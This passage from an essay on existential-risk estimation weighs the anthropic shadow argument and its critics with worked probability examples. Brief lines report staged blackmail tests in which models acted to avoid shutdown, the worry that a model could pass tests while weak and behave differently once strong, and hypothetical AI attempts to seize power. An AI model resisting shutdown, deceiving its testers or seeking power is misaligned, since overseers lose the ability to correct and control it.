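He argues that nobody can measure these probabilities. History can't be rerun thousands of times, so he thinks a stated chance of 0.01 or 0.0001 mainly expresses the speaker's confidence. He expects such numbers to be too high, because vivid disasters come to mind easily and because people who predict doom seem serious while calmer people seem naive. These biases are real, but he leaves out those that lower estimates, such as the tendency to assume that tomorrow will be like today. He also describes the exotic scenarios as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but nobody can know that an unknown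 probability is minuscule.

He also makes arguments specific to AI, which he compares to the Year 2000 bug. He says that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two evolved together in humans, but that engineers can design one without the other. He finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

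These claims, unlike the list of failed prophecies, are about how AI works, so evidence about AI can support or weaken them. The staged blackmail tests somewhat weaken the first claim, because the models acted to avoid a shutdown although nobody had designed them to want power. On the second claim, developers do test their models, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a model could pass every test while it is weak and behave differently once it is strong.

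### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

Nobody can look back on the extinction of humanity, so every historical record will show that it has never happened. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes survivors underestimate the risk.

In the simplest example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. This gives a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of extinction. People survive to check the record in 55% of cases, and they find an eruption in one in 11 of those. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, nobody would find one in the record. They conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for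 events certain to wipe out humanity.

They limit the claim to poorly understood hazards that could have killed our ancestors and that are estimated mainly from the Earth's own record, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. The effect is weaker for exploding stars, because astronomers can count those in other galaxies. They also acknowledge that deep history usually provides little information about man-made hazards.

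*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an online reply to Ryan Briggs, applies the idea to prophecy. Briggs had compared AI warnings to failed announcements of a coming god. The reply argues that "doomsday preachers may be great at their job", since people can discover that a preacher was wrong only if the world survives.

A reader named Toby Crisford objected in the comments with an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias and, if it lands heads, probably paints a blue tile red. People who still have a blue tile have seen fewer heads, on average, than the coin's bias would suggest. But they don't need to correct for this, because they already know how the flips landed, and the tile's color adds no information about the bias.

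An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a coin once. Half have a coin that lands heads 50% of the time, and half have one that lands heads 10% of the time. When a coin lands heads, the tile turns red 90% of the time.

| Coin | Tails, blue tile | Heads, blue tile | Heads, red tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% heads | 250 people | 25 people | 225 people |
| 10% heads | 450 people | 5 people | 45 people |

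Among the people with the first coin and a blue tile, only 25 out of 275 saw heads, or one in 11, the same as in the volcano example. But someone who saw tails is one of 700 people, 250 of whom have the first coin, so the chance that they have the first coin is 36%. Looking at the tile doesn't change that chance, because everyone who saw tails has a blue one.

Blue tiles are associated with fewer heads, but also with the safer coin. A person who ignored the second fact would put the chance of having the first coin at 48%, which is too high. Crisford thought being alive is like having a blue tile. The essay's author replied that people can see a red tile but nobody can observe being dead. Crisford agreed that this was a difference but couldn't see why it should change the answer.

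*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) objects to the claim that survival is no evidence about the size of a risk, using a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence, the player would have no reason to prefer keeping the same gun for the next round over switching. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, and players who switch survive about once in 1,000 games. A reader argued that people should take their own survival as given, because they could never have observed anything else, but later withdrew the argument.

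Whether survival counts as evidence can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose the risk of extinction from some natural hazard is 1% per century on one theory and 50% on another, and humanity has lived with the hazard for ten centuries. The chance of surviving that long is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, on the first theory and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, on the second. If survival counts as evidence, it favors the lower risk by about 926 to 1, so even someone who was 99% sure of the higher risk should become about 90% sure of the lower one. If survival doesn't count, those ten centuries shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

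### Jack, Jill and the case against the shadow

The fullest published criticism is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't hurt her. Jill could have watched life on Earth die out, so its long survival is evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should give either of them evidence about volcanoes.

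Supporters of the selection effect often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Thomas answers that this depends on why the holes are so big. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues make the mistake Crisford described, because they correct the record for the survivors' luck but forget that survival is more likely when the risk is low. When he includes both effects, they cancel, and the observed frequency is again a sound estimate.

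Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 study of natural extinction by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. That record supports an annual extinction risk of one in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that selection might distort this result, but Thomas argues that it doesn't. The result also bears on Pinker's claim that the present is uniquely safe because we now have the technology to deflect an asteroid or cool a volcano. If natural extinction was already that unlikely, protection against it removes only a small risk, and a new technology wouldn't have to be very dangerous to outweigh the gain.

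Thomas also argues that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's correction to the safety argument for particle colliders was unnecessary and made the universe look slightly more dangerous. They used the date of the Earth's formation instead of relying on its survival, and concluded with 95% confidence that the typical wait for an event that destroys our region of space is at least 2.5 billion years. Using survival directly raises that figure to 4.5 billion years.

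Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Thomas starts from the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and he accepts that this is contentious. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, instead propose asking how likely it is both that someone with exactly your memories would exist and that a random choice among everyone who ever lives would pick you.

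Your existence is more likely in a safe world, because a safe world is more likely to last until your century, but the random choice favors a dangerous world, because a short history has fewer people to choose from. If every century in the ten-century example has the same population and nobody lives on other planets, the evidence still favors the lower risk, by about 218 to 1 instead of 926 to 1.

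Crisford found that something like the original selection effect returns in a special case, where the universe has many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their own planet's history. A reader commenting on Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shared Thomas's paper, said they knew of nobody who had argued for that choice of comparison.

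In the same discussion, Scott Alexander asked how the criticism fits with the fact that people naturally find themselves on a planet that can support life, although most planets can't. The reply was that Earth's long survival is evidence that Earth is safe, but not that a typical planet is. Selection can make people too optimistic about other planets without making them too optimistic about their own.

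### Prophecies that would have left witnesses

If Thomas is right, the selection effect doesn't excuse the doomsday preachers' record of failure. Suppose each of 200 independent prophecies of extinction had a 10% chance of coming true. Humanity would have had less than one chance in a billion of outliving them all, so its survival is strong evidence that the preachers were less reliable than that. It is weaker evidence against a 1% chance per prophecy, because all 200 would then fail about 13% of the time.

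This argument doesn't apply to many religious prophecies, because people would have survived to see them come true. Camping expected God to take the faithful to heaven on Judgment Day and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth for five months, so billions of people could have confirmed his prophecy.

The dispute about selection matters much less for AI than either side of the prophecy debate might hope. Ten centuries of survival are no evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone or be harmless, because it didn't exist during that time and people would have survived either way. Survival alongside today's models is some evidence that those models can't destroy humanity, but few people thought they could.

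Forecasts of partial disasters avoid the problem because survivors could check them. Suppose the natural hazard in the ten-century example also caused disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, independently of extinction and equally often. Ten centuries without such a disaster would favor the lower risk by the same 926 to 1. Survivors could have observed one, so this result holds even if one's own survival is no evidence about the risk.

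Forecasters can use the same approach for AI by predicting smaller disasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has done. If AI systems are likely to make several clumsy attempts to seize power before one succeeds, people can count the failures. Counting failures can't test a theory in which the first serious attempt kills everyone.
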